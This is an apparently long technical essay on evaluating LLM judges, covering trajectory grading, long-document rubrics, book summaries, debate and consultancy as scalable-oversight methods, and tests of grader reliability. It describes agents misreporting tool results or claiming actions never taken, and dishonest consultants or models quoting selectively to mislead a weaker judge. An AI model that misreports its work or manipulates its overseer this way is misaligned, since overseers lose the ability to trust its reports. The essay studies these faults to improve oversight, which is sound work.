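Shi and colleagues say the cost is substantially higher but give no figures. Their budget limited the main comparison to two models with tools. Each office-document run needed its own cloud machine, and they excluded tasks whose end state varied between replays. Allowing the judge more turns improved its scores but presumably added to the cost. Reading the steps added much less overhead in Mohammadi's study. The step judge used less than twice as many input tokens as the reply-only judge and took 10 seconds per run instead of 3.5, but those runs were only about six steps long.

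A team usually cannot replay actions in a live business system. Repeating a payment, for example, would send the money again. Instead, the team would need to copy the relevant records as soon as the run ends, before anyone else changes them, and let the judge inspect the copy. If the team can state exactly what the records should contain, a program can check the copy against that, which costs less than using a judge with tools.

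### The least access that reveals each fault

The table lists the narrowest view that could reveal each fault. A judge with that view may still miss the fault, as the step judge missed most invented promises.

| Fault | Least access | What else the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| The reply openly leaves the request unresolved | Final reply | Nothing |
| The agent skipped a required check | List of calls | The operator's procedure |
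| The agent repeated a lookup instead of reading the policy | List of calls | The operator's procedure |
| The reply claims an action that the agent never attempted | List of calls | Instructions to check each claim |
| The agent used an invented product code | Full trajectory | Instructions to trace each argument to its source |
| The agent paid despite a negative check, or paid the wrong amount | Full trajectory | The operator's refund rules |
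| The reply or handover note misreports a tool result | Full trajectory | Instructions to check each claim |
| A payment went through twice but the log shows one confirmation | End state | The expected records |
| A finished file or slide does not meet the request | End state | Tools to open it, and clear criteria |

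## Grading answers about long documents

When the evidence is a long document, a team can give the judge a rubric, a few passages from the document, or the whole text. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant when a 200-page office lease allows subletting. Clause 12 requires the landlord's written consent, and clause 31 requires notice to the insurer. Schedule 4 reserves ground-floor offices for the tenant's own use, which rules out subletting them, and Schedule 7 sets a £500 fee. The rubric includes all of these terms except the fee. A search for passages that resemble the reply returns only clause 12. The table shows whether each judge can catch a fault in the reply.

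| Fault in the reply | Rubric only | Clause 12 only | Whole lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| It claims that tenants need no consent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It allows subletting on the ground floor | Yes | No | Yes, if the judge finds Schedule 4 |
| It leaves out the notice to the insurer | Yes | No | Yes, if the judge finds clause 31 |
| It claims that there is no fee | No | No | Yes, if the judge finds Schedule 7 |

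Only the whole lease could expose every fault, but the judge then has to find a few lines in 200 pages.

Strong judges seem able to grade answers about documents of moderate length. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports results on LongRewardBench, where a judge reads a long text and picks the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 picked correctly about 81% of the time whether the text was 4,000 or 64,000 tokens long. Kev-4B, a small model, picked correctly 78% of the time at 4,000 tokens, but its accuracy was about 20 points lower at 8,000.

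A novel can be 15 times as long as the longest of those texts. In WildTrace, the benchmark of questions about long reports and novels, the tested systems had the full document, and the best earned 75.3% of the available credit. A judge with the whole novel would have to find the same scattered passages that the systems did, although checking an answer is easier than writing one because the answer tells the judge what to look for.

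### Rubrics for documents of up to a million tokens

Chen and colleagues gave WildTrace's judges the question, a rubric and the answer, but not the source documents. The 481 tasks draw on 214 documents, a few of them longer than a million tokens.

One task asks for a comparison of two episodes in a novel of about 950,000 tokens. In each, a missing message makes an innocent person look guilty. Jack Tanerton appears to defy the Rector by going to sea, but Aunt Dean had burned the letter that told him not to go. Mamie Lee comes home with a child and no proof of marriage, and her husband later returns with the certificate and an explanation for his silence. The evidence for the first episode is about 9% of the way through the book, and the evidence for the second is about 80% through. For full credit, an answer must contrast the deliberate suppression in Jack's case with the missing proof and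 failed contact in Mamie's. Qwen3.7-Plus treated both as the same general misunderstanding and scored 36.7 out of 100. A judge with the rubric can recognise that weakness without reading the novel.

The judge can do this only because Chen and colleagues had already compared the rubric with the source. They first found linked passages in each document, then wrote a question, a reference answer and a rubric around them. Each candidate task had to pass several checks:

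1. Strong models tried to answer without the document. If they could recover the core of the answer, the task failed.
2. Reviewers and models compared every fact in the rubric with the text around the passage it came from.
3. Several models answered with the relevant passages in front of them. Facts outside the common core of their answers came out of the rubric.
4. The builders removed each passage in turn, and also tried each one alone, to confirm that the answer needed them all.
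5. People inspected the passages, the question, the answer and the rubric.

The checks left 481 of 3,506 candidates. The first, a closed-book test, rejected 38%. Like removing the image from a visual question, it catches questions a model can answer without the source, since the model may have learned a novel's plot from the book or a summary. *SagaScale* (2026), another benchmark built on novels, also has a closed-book test. Private documents need one too, because a model can often guess a standard contract term.

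The checks give good reason to trust the facts in the rubric, but they mostly cover the passages those facts came from, so they could miss a line elsewhere in the novel that changes the answer. The third check could also remove an important fact that models tend to overlook. Like a reference answer, the rubric does not catch invented details that contradict none of its facts. The prompt may have encouraged such details by telling the tested systems to include every specific detail from the text.

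### What changed when the judge saw the evidence

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges without the source were too generous by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 124 answers twice, first with only the usual rubric and then also with the correct facts and the passages supporting them. The average score rose from 65.8 to 69.4 the second time, but 6% of the answers lost 20 points or more.

This is fair evidence that the rubric did not generally inflate scores. The choice of judge affected scores more, since the three judges' averages ranged from 60.9 to 67.4. The judges still ranked the 18 systems in nearly the same order, so the scores seem reliable enough for comparing systems.

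Individual grades are less certain. The large drops lowered the average by at least 1.2 points, so the other answers must have gained about 5 points each. The judge may have recognised correct statements that the rubric worded differently, or the passages may have made it too lenient. Without human grades for the 124 answers, we cannot tell which explanation is right. Some of the changes may also be due to chance.

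Six per cent of 124 is only seven or eight answers, so even if the sample is representative, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%. The comparison also covers only one judge and leaves out errors the judge could not have detected in either round. In the second round the judge saw the passages the rubric came from, not the whole document, so it still could not check a claim about another chapter.

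A separate check compared the three judges' average with scores from two experts on 60 answers. The two sets of scores correlated at about 0.85 and had almost the same mean, but typically differed by 14 points on a given answer. The experts worked from quotations of the key facts and corrected drafts that a model had written, which may have drawn their scores towards the judges'. To estimate what all these graders missed, someone would have to regrade a sample with the full documents.

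### How much of the source to show

If nobody has time to write a rubric for each question, the judge can be given passages from the source instead. Kumar and colleagues tested how many passages a judge needs, using 166 RAGTruth answers, 33 of them error-free. For each claim in an answer, they selected the three most similar sentences in the source, which came to 11% of the text. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, always had the question and a list of error types. The last column counts separate complaints, so one answer can receive several.

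| What the judge received | Recall | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole source | 0.927 | 3.36 |
| Nearest 11% | 0.908 | 3.73 |
| Everything except that 11% | 0.870 | nearly 10 |
| Whole source in numbered sentences, with a citation required for each complaint | 0.922 | 2.88 |

The judge kept 98% of its recall when it had only the nearest 11% of sentences, but it also kept 94% when it had everything except those sentences, presumably because it flagged whatever it could no longer confirm. Recall is therefore weak evidence for showing only the nearest sentences. False complaints are more informative, since they rose by about a tenth when the judge had only the nearest sentences and almost tripled when it had only the rest. This suggests the nearest sentences mattered mainly because they let the judge confirm correct claims.

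Requiring the judge to cite a source sentence cut false complaints by 14%, or about 16 fewer complaints across 33 error-free answers in a single run. Recall barely changed, although the rule could in principle suppress valid complaints about invented details, which have no source sentence to cite. The recall figures rely on the lenient matching method described earlier.

Showing the judge the wrong passages did far more harm than showing it too many. In a separate test, giving the judge the source for a different question raised its recall from 0.61 with no source to 0.76, but also raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Recall rose because the judge flagged more text, and some of the extra complaints happened to identify real errors. With the right source, recall was 0.92 and false complaints fell to 7.5. Adding ten irrelevant documents to the right source lowered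 recall only to 0.87. If a search is unreliable, it is safer to include extra passages than to rely on a few.

RAGTruth's sources are short, so these results may not carry over to a 200-page lease. Preselecting the evidence did not help on HaluEval's summaries of longer documents, where even the whole source had barely helped. Balanced accuracy was 0.680 with preselection and 0.692 without it.

Kumar and colleagues also tried having the judge restate the source before judging those summaries. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, although the restatements were largely faithful. It fell to about 0.645 when the judge restated the rubric instead, so the drop may have come from the extra writing rather than from losing details of the source.

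### What the nearest passages leave out

A search based only on a reply's claims cannot target what the reply omits. The faulty reply about the lease never mentions the insurer, so nothing leads the search to clause 31. Adding the tenant's question to the search would help if clause 31 contains the word "sublet". Exceptions are harder to find because they often use different terms, as Schedule 4 does when it reserves offices for the tenant's own use.

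Claims that something is absent are even harder to grade. A judge who sees only excerpts of a lease can refute "The lease sets no fee" if one of them sets a fee, but can't confirm it, because the rest of the lease might set one.

Some automatic checkers can miss an exception even after the search has found it. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six of them on long sources. For each summary sentence *s*, their procedure finds the *K* most similar source sentences and adds neighbouring sentences to make snippets *d*₁ to *d*ₖ, where *k* = *K*. A checker *M* scores the sentence against each snippet, and the procedure keeps the best score:

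score(*s*) = max { *M*(*s*, *d*₁), …, *M*(*s*, *d*ₖ) }.

Suppose a summary of the lease claims that any tenant may sublet with consent. The claim scores well against Clause 12, which seems to support it. A low score against Schedule 4 doesn't affect the result, because the procedure keeps only the highest score.

The same rule works poorly for claims whose support is spread across several places. Mujahid and colleagues found that sentences resembling many parts of the source tended to score lower on court judgments and science-fiction stories, but higher on collections of research papers, perhaps because several papers made the same point. Longer snippets usually raised scores. For example, the average score from one checker, AlignScore, on the court judgments rose from 0.36 with the matched sentence alone to 0.64 with two neighbouring sentences on each side. Without human labels to compare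 against, it is unclear how much of that rise came from more accurate scoring rather than more lenient scoring.

A judge that reads the retrieved passages together can at least weigh a rule against its exception. For contracts, the search should also follow cross-references and retrieve definitions and schedules. Checking a claim that something is absent from the document requires a keyword search of the full text or a judge that reads all of it. The team should not leave the choice of passages to the model under review, since it could select those that favor its answer.

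### Judging summaries of books

Book summaries combine these difficulties, because a fault may depend on any page. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attempt to grade summaries without reading the whole book. The GPT-3 models it used could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. They summarised passages of about 600 tokens, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. Human labellers judged each summary only against the text it summarised, which at higher levels was a set of earlier summaries. The researchers estimated that collecting feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

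The labellers could not catch errors that depended on the rest of the book. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the model wrote that this was a marriage proposal, but the wider chapter shows that it was an invitation to dance. Some clues in a mystery look trivial until the ending, so a summary of an early chapter may reasonably leave them out, and they never reach the next level.

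For each of 40 new books, Wu and colleagues asked two people who had read the book to rate the finished summary. These readers gave much lower ratings than labellers had given at any single step, which the researchers attribute to errors building up from level to level. The researchers would have preferred to let labellers consult the original text when a summary was confusing, but they did not because the models had a short context and it would have meant extra work for labellers.

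*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents HAMLET, a benchmark that gives a model a whole novel, about 100,000 tokens on average, and asks for a summary that answers a question about one 4,000-token section. The judge checks the summary against that section alone. The table shows how often each grader agreed with experts on whether the text supported a summary sentence.

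| Grader | Text shown | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, using an earlier method called FineSurE | Whole novel | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o, using HAMLET | One section | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, using HAMLET | One section | 64.3% |
| Crowd workers, using HAMLET | One section | 67.8% |

Grading with one section also cut the cost from $10.50 to $0.53. But the first two rows differ in method as well as amount of text, and GPT-4o is old, so current judges may grade better when given a whole novel. GPT-4o mini's result shows that providing the right section does not make up for a weak judge.

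In HAMLET, Deng and colleagues also avoided the hardest part of passage selection by writing each question from a known section, so they didn't have to search for it. But a summary sentence that correctly draws on another chapter could still look unsupported. This may partly explain why, on questions about the plot, the judge accepted only 27% of sentences that matched none of the section's listed facts, compared with 55% of all sentences.

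HAMLET uses those lists to detect omissions. A model extracts facts from each section at three levels, from broad themes to small details, and the judge marks which ones appear in the summary. GPT-4o agreed with experts on 98.1% of these decisions. The summaries covered at least 76% of the themes but at most 38% of the details. A short summary has to leave out most details, so a team that uses such a list should mark which facts are essential. *LongSumEval* (2026) instead has a model try to answer questions about the document from the summary alone. If the model answers "unanswerable", the summary may have left something out.

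When grading a summary of a famous book, the judge may also draw on what it learned about the book in training. In *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025), models scored summaries that models had written from memory. Llama 3.1 8B criticized a summary of Philip K. Dick's *The Man in the High Castle* for focusing on time travel, which the novel does not contain. It also criticized an ending about multiple realities as unrelated to the book. The second criticism is doubtful because the novel is set in a world where the Axis powers won the war, and it ends with an oracle suggesting that they really lost. A judge has not been trained on a company's unpublished report, so its results on well-known novels may not predict how well it grades a summary of that report.

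## Letting the judged models supply the evidence

A model that has read the evidence can quote it to a judge that has not. This saves the team from writing a rubric for each question or running a search, but the model might quote only what supports its own answer.

WebGPT (OpenAI, 2021) searched the web and attached passages from the pages it used, so that people rating its answers could check them without repeating the research. GopherCite (DeepMind, 2022) backed its answers with verbatim quotations. A program can check a quotation by searching the source for the same words, and the judge does not need to see the rest of the source.

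A successful check shows that the quoted words appear in the text, but the quotation can still be unrepresentative or irrelevant. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes an exchange about why a family in a science-fiction story is travelling, in which neither model's quotation states the reason. One model argues that they are missionaries who want to colonise planets, and quotes a character's plan to raise many children in a new community. The other argues that they want to make money, and quotes the grandfather's boast about having made a hundred million dollars.

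### One advocate or two

Suppose a library has these (invented) rules:

> Members may borrow any map for up to two weeks. Borrowers must carry maps in the tube provided. Maps printed before 1900 may be consulted only in the reading room.

The question is whether a member may take home a harbour chart printed in 1874. The judge knows the question and the two possible answers, but has not read the rules.

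In a consultancy, one informed model argues for one answer:

1. The researchers assign the model an answer, which is the wrong one half the time.
2. The model argues for it and quotes the rules. A program marks which quotations are genuine.
3. The judge may ask questions, and the model replies.
4. After a few rounds, the judge picks an answer.

A consultant assigned "yes" quotes the first sentence, which passes the check. If the judge asks about exceptions, the consultant can bring up the carrying tube. A consultant arguing for "yes" could produce the same transcript if the rules had no exception for old maps. The judge could therefore see it in two cases with different right answers.

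In a debate, two informed models argue for opposing answers:

1. Each model writes an opening argument without seeing the other's.
2. In later rounds, each model reads the transcript so far and replies.
3. The judge reads the whole transcript and picks an answer.

The "yes" debater quotes the first sentence and the "no" debater quotes the third. The judge then has the rule and its exception, and can work out that the exception covers a chart from 1874. In a debate, the judge can also learn from a missing quotation. If the rules had no exception, the "no" debater would have nothing to quote, and the judge could count that in favour of "yes". This inference is only as reliable as the "no" debater's search for exceptions.

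In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems on tasks too complicated to judge directly. Their theoretical argument is an analogy with computational complexity. A judge with limited time who checks a single argument can settle questions in NP, where a correct "yes" has a short proof. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, which is thought to be much larger. Rebuttal adds this power because each debater can direct the judge to the weakest step in the other's case.

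They also ran a small experiment in which the evidence was an image of a handwritten digit. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels, and two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Competition raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Choosing the pixels well was enough to give the judge most of what it needed. A pixel is much like a checked quotation, since an agent can choose which one to show but adds no explanation.

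### Reading questions about a story

Most later experiments use the hard questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, many of them science-fiction stories. Most readers got these hard questions wrong when they had 45 seconds to search the text, but could answer them with unlimited time. One debater defends the correct answer and the other defends a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

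The first two experiments found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had professional writers argue for each answer and select up to three quotations. The judges were 194 crowd workers with 90 seconds per question. They could open the story and click on a quotation to see it in context, so the story was hard to use but not hidden. Accuracy varied with how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer:

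| What the judge had for 90 seconds | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Story | 63–70% |
| Story and quotations | 72–74% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 68–72% |

The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added rebuttals and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judges could abstain, and when the scoring favored abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, they answered wrongly about 13% of the time with or without arguments.

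Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story completely from the judges. Nineteen people, most of them from a university debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could quote up to 250 characters per turn, and the interface highlighted verbatim text. Judges asked questions and decided when to stop, and each extra round slightly lowered their score. They were right after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. An average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story, or about a thousand characters.

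When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage of debate disappeared. Judges were right after 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. GPT-4 consultants were also less convincing than human consultants when defending the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time with GPT-4 and 60% of the time with humans.

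In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, GPT-4-Turbo debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one a second model rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with 150 words per debater per round. A program marked every quotation as verified or unverified, and the judges were told to trust only the verified ones. The table compares the paper's results with those of Michael and colleagues.

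| Judge and debaters | No story | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 74% | 84% | 92.5% |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 80% | 78% | 92.5% |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| GPT-4-Turbo judging itself (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

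Some figures in the outer columns are estimates. Michael and colleagues did not test judges without the story, but nearly all their judges started close to even odds. Their 92.5% comes from debaters' opinions of the answer key. The 89% is the accuracy of QuALITY's annotators on a slightly harder set of questions.

A useful summary is the share of the evidence gap that debate closes:

share closed = (debate − no story) / (whole story − no story).

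Debate closed 62% of the gap for the GPT-4-Turbo judge, or (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), while consultancy closed 13%. For people judging GPT-4-Turbo, debate closed between 70% and 97%, depending on how close to perfect their accuracy would have been if they had read the whole story.

Kenton and colleagues repeated the hidden-text design on QuALITY and two other datasets, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters and four models as judges. Three of the judges did better after a debate than after a consultancy or with only the question. The weakest, Gemma 7B, did no better after a debate than with only the question. All four did best when they read the article, so a team that can show its judge the evidence should do that first.

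### Why the results seem to conflict

Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped judges who already had quotations and access to the story. The later studies instead compared debate with no help or with a single advocate, so the benefit they measured includes the effect of the quotations.

Khan and colleagues separated the effects of quotations and arguments by giving a GPT-4-Turbo judge the debaters' quotations, their arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. The researchers suggest that free text gives the debater with the wrong answer more room to mislead. The crowd workers also benefited from quotations but not from arguments. The studies therefore agree more than their titles suggest.

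GPT-4 debaters probably failed in 2023 because they debated poorly, quoting little and repeating themselves. Conversation with the judge is less likely to explain the differences. Human judges who could question the GPT-4-Turbo debaters were no more accurate than those who read a fixed transcript, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round of debate and three.

### Is debate only a way to pass on information?

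One objection to these results is that debate wins because it gives the judge pieces of the hidden text. We should expect a judge who has seen the decisive sentence to do better than one who has seen none of the text. Kenton and colleagues add that a tool for verifying quotations may not exist for the problems debate is ultimately meant for, such as judging a superhuman system's reasoning.

Consultancy is a fairer comparison because it also supplies quotations, but it is weak because half the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. A judge that always agrees with the consultant will be right exactly half the time, and model judges come close to always agreeing. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the GPT-4-Turbo judge in the earlier study agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time.

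Arnesen and colleagues therefore added two stronger baselines. They trained a GPT-4-Turbo judge to be less agreeable and better calibrated, then tested it on 433 QuALITY questions without showing it the stories. The advocates were small Llama 3 models trained to persuade it.

| What the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, assigned an answer at random | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
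| A consultant for each answer, read side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the gain came from hearing a case for both answers. The last two rows differ mainly in whether the advocates could read and answer each other, which added only two points. Single-round debates, in which nobody could reply, produced equally accurate verdicts. In the library example, the "no" debater can quote the rule about old maps in its opening argument, without waiting for a rebuttal. The rebuttals that the theory relies on contributed little on these questions, though better debaters might get more out of them.

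Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to using the judge's accuracy at all. They propose the agent score difference, which measures how much a model gains by arguing for the truth:

ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after a model has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1 because they come from separate runs.

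The measure detects a judge that gives either answer a probability of 1 when a model argues for it. Such a judge can be very accurate, because current models usually choose correct answers, but its agent score difference is zero and its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

Kenton and colleagues observed a milder version of this when they let Gemini 1.5 Pro choose which answer to defend. It chose correctly on 88% of the questions where the article was hidden from the judge. Judges were more accurate overall when it argued alone than when it faced an opponent, because they usually agreed with it and it was usually right. But when it chose the wrong answer, judges caught the error much more often if there was an opponent. For a team that needs a grader to catch faults, an opponent may be worth including despite some extra false alarms.

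Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested their measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with a GPT-4o mini judge and, in some runs, a calculator that only the advocates could use. They used a version of the score that runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42 and the judge answering alone scored 1.24, a small difference for 100 questions. A single argument, with no questions from the judge, scored 1.23. Consultancy, in which the judge also asked questions, scored only 0.28 to 0.37. The researchers suspect that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate.

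This answers the objection only in part. The judge could read every mathematics problem, so the experiment does not show what debate adds when a text is hidden. On a QuALITY question, quotations would also raise the agent score difference, because a judge that has seen the decisive sentence rewards the model that told the truth. The agent score difference shows whether a procedure rewards honesty, but not whether the quotations or the arguments are the cause.

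The objection matters less for a team whose judge lacks evidence the model had than for researchers who hope to supervise superhuman reasoning, because the team wants information to reach the judge.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate with nothing hidden from the judge. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic (another instance of the same model) agreed or disagreed with it. No model had to argue for an answer it had not chosen. A weaker judge, which could read the problem and the solution, decided whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the first model defended its solution without a critic.

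The last column gives the change in the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, when the critic took part.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
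| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |

In the three pairs that improved, the judge's recall rose by 7 to 10 points and its false alarm rate stayed about the same. The critic in these pairs was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

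Results are also mixed on factual topics when there is no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people chose between two claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it near 50%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller gain for people judging claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell slightly after consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

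The people in the first of these studies were not far above chance even after a debate. Human judges of the hidden stories reached 84% to 88% accuracy, probably in part because a checked quotation could settle the question. When the debaters have no shared text to quote, the judge has to decide whose account of the facts to believe.

### When quotations can replace the evidence

Quotations work best when the decisive evidence is short. The rule about old maps is one sentence long, and even QuALITY questions that needed more context usually depended on a few excerpts. But no excerpt can convey the median of thousands of device records or the tone of a recorded call.

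No quotation can prove that something is absent either, but an opponent's reply can help the judge. For one story used by Parrish and colleagues, the question was what an alien ship wanted with its passengers. One answer required bounty hunters, and the writer arguing against it said that the story never mentions any. Quoting a single mention would have refuted this, but the rebuttal offered only "context clues". A judge who trusts the opponent to have searched the story can reasonably conclude that it contains no mention.

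Someone must also have a reason to quote the evidence. Michael and colleagues examined the cases their judges got wrong. In 13 of the 25 consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent would have had a reason to supply it, but in 11 of the 24 debates, the debater with the right answer had not made good use of important evidence. Incentives also affected how much the trained Llama models quoted. Debaters trained to win quoted nearly twice as many words as before, while consultants trained to persuade quoted 70% fewer, although the decrease was barely significant.

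Two copies of one model may overlook the same exception. The judge then sees no objection and may become more confident in the wrong answer, so an opponent from a different model family is probably safer.

A team without an opponent can have the judge choose what to inspect. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of a model that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser checks requirements against fixed records, and a passed check counts as evidence only if it had a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model answered. If there are *J* requirements and the organiser picks one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/*J*. After *n* independent checks, the chance that it has passed them all is at most

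(1 − 1/*J*)ⁿ.

If one of 20 requirements has a conflict, it takes 59 random checks, with repeats allowed, to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Checking every requirement once would be quicker. Random checks are more useful when a false claim would fail in many places. But opening 20 pages of a 200-page lease at random would find a single exception only 10% of the time, whereas an opponent that has read the lease can point straight to it.

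Finally, the judge must be able to weigh the evidence it receives. Gemma 7B did not benefit from debates that helped stronger judges. Michael and colleagues' human judges also missed a clear argument for the right answer in 9 of the 24 debates they got wrong. A judge's confidence can help identify doubtful verdicts. When Khan and colleagues discarded human judges' verdicts on fixed transcripts if confidence was below 75%, they kept 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were right. Model judges were overconfident, so a similar threshold would protect a team less from wrong verdicts.

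Debate also requires both debaters to read the whole source. A team that can give two models the whole source could usually have one of them act as the judge. Debate makes more sense when the final decision belongs to someone who cannot read all of the source, such as a manager who has only ten minutes or an outside auditor who is allowed to see only excerpts of a patient's file. It may also suit a team that does not trust any single informed model to give the verdict.

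The experiments suggest that a fairly simple procedure would capture most of the benefit:

1. The model under review gives its answer and the quotations that support it.
2. A second model with the same evidence quotes whatever counts most strongly against the answer.
3. A program deletes any quotation that it cannot find in the source, because model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to.
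4. The program adds the sentences on either side of each remaining quotation, so that neither model can cut off a qualification.
5. The judge reads the quotations before any argument, and may answer "cannot determine".

In the library example, the fourth step would not help a judge who had received only the first sentence. The exception comes two sentences later, so the second model would still have to find it.

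## Testing the grader before relying on it

A team can test a judge before anyone acts on its grades, whether the judge works from a reference answer, a rubric or a set of quotations. The table lists five tests in the order to run them. The first shows roughly how large the problem is, and the others help explain it.

| Test | What a bad result means | A fault the test cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
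| Regrade a random sample with the evidence | Verdicts change once the judge sees the evidence | One that the judge misses with and without the evidence |
| Grade cases of known quality | The judge cannot tell clearly good answers from clearly bad ones | A subtle fault in an ordinary answer |
| Plant faults | The judge flags faulty cases no more often than their clean twins | A kind of fault that nobody thought to plant |
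| Remove or swap the evidence | Verdicts stay the same, so they do not depend on the evidence | A mistake in the evidence or the stand-in |
| Allow "cannot tell" | The judge decides cases that its view leaves open | A fault that leaves the view looking complete |

### Regrade a random sample with the evidence

The team draws a random sample of outputs, including ones that passed, and has the same judge grade each one twice, once with its usual view and once with the evidence added, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The team counts changes in each direction separately because they can cancel out. On the 562 marked errors in RAGTruth, Kumar and colleagues found that the informed judge caught 173 errors that the blind judge missed, but missed 25 that the blind judge caught. In the WildTrace regrading, the average score rose even though some answers lost 20 points or more.

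Some verdicts change by chance, so the team should also run the judge twice on the usual view and see how often its verdicts differ. Any changes beyond that rate come from the added material, but they are not necessarily improvements.

In the peer-context study by Guerra and colleagues, judges rated the same answers with and without the supposed views of six other people. On questions that invite common misconceptions, Mistral 7B tended to give higher ratings when all six people were right and lower ones when all six were wrong. Four other judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini, shifted the other way, and a sixth barely moved. Averaging over these judges could hide the effect. The measure shows only that the six people's views changed a judge's rating of the same answer, not whether the judge agreed with them. In the regrading test, the judge should therefore receive only material that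 the output had to comply with.

Relevant material can also mislead a judge if it is incomplete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) asked judges whether cited documents were still in force, and gave them a publisher's record of which documents had replaced which. With a correct record, the judges did almost as well as a simple lookup. After the researchers deleted some entries, the judges caught markedly fewer of the affected citations than they had from the texts alone, usually without comment. When the record was labeled unverified or incomplete, three of the four judges largely recovered their text-only performance, but their false alarms returned too. Testing only with complete records would not reveal this weakness.

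### Grade cases of known quality

Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, had models write full legal opinions on 81 German public-law exam cases. Three judges scored each opinion from 0 to 100 against a reference solution, which ran to about 7,000 words on average, and the median counted. The researchers also submitted three answers of known quality for each case:

- The case's own reference solution scored 100 every time.
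- The reference solution to a different case scored 0. It was expert-written and full of citations, so a judge that rewarded legal style would have scored it well.
- A copy of the facts scored 0. A judge that rewarded mentions of the right people and events might have given it some credit.

Zubaer and colleagues call these endpoints "the easy case", since a judge that has the reference can recognise a copy of it without legal judgment. The same three judges agreed at the ends of the scale but gave Claude Opus 5 average scores of 70, 74 and 90, so they agreed less on good but imperfect answers. A team should add harder cases, such as a correct answer in different words, the reference with one step missing, and the reference with one conclusion reversed.

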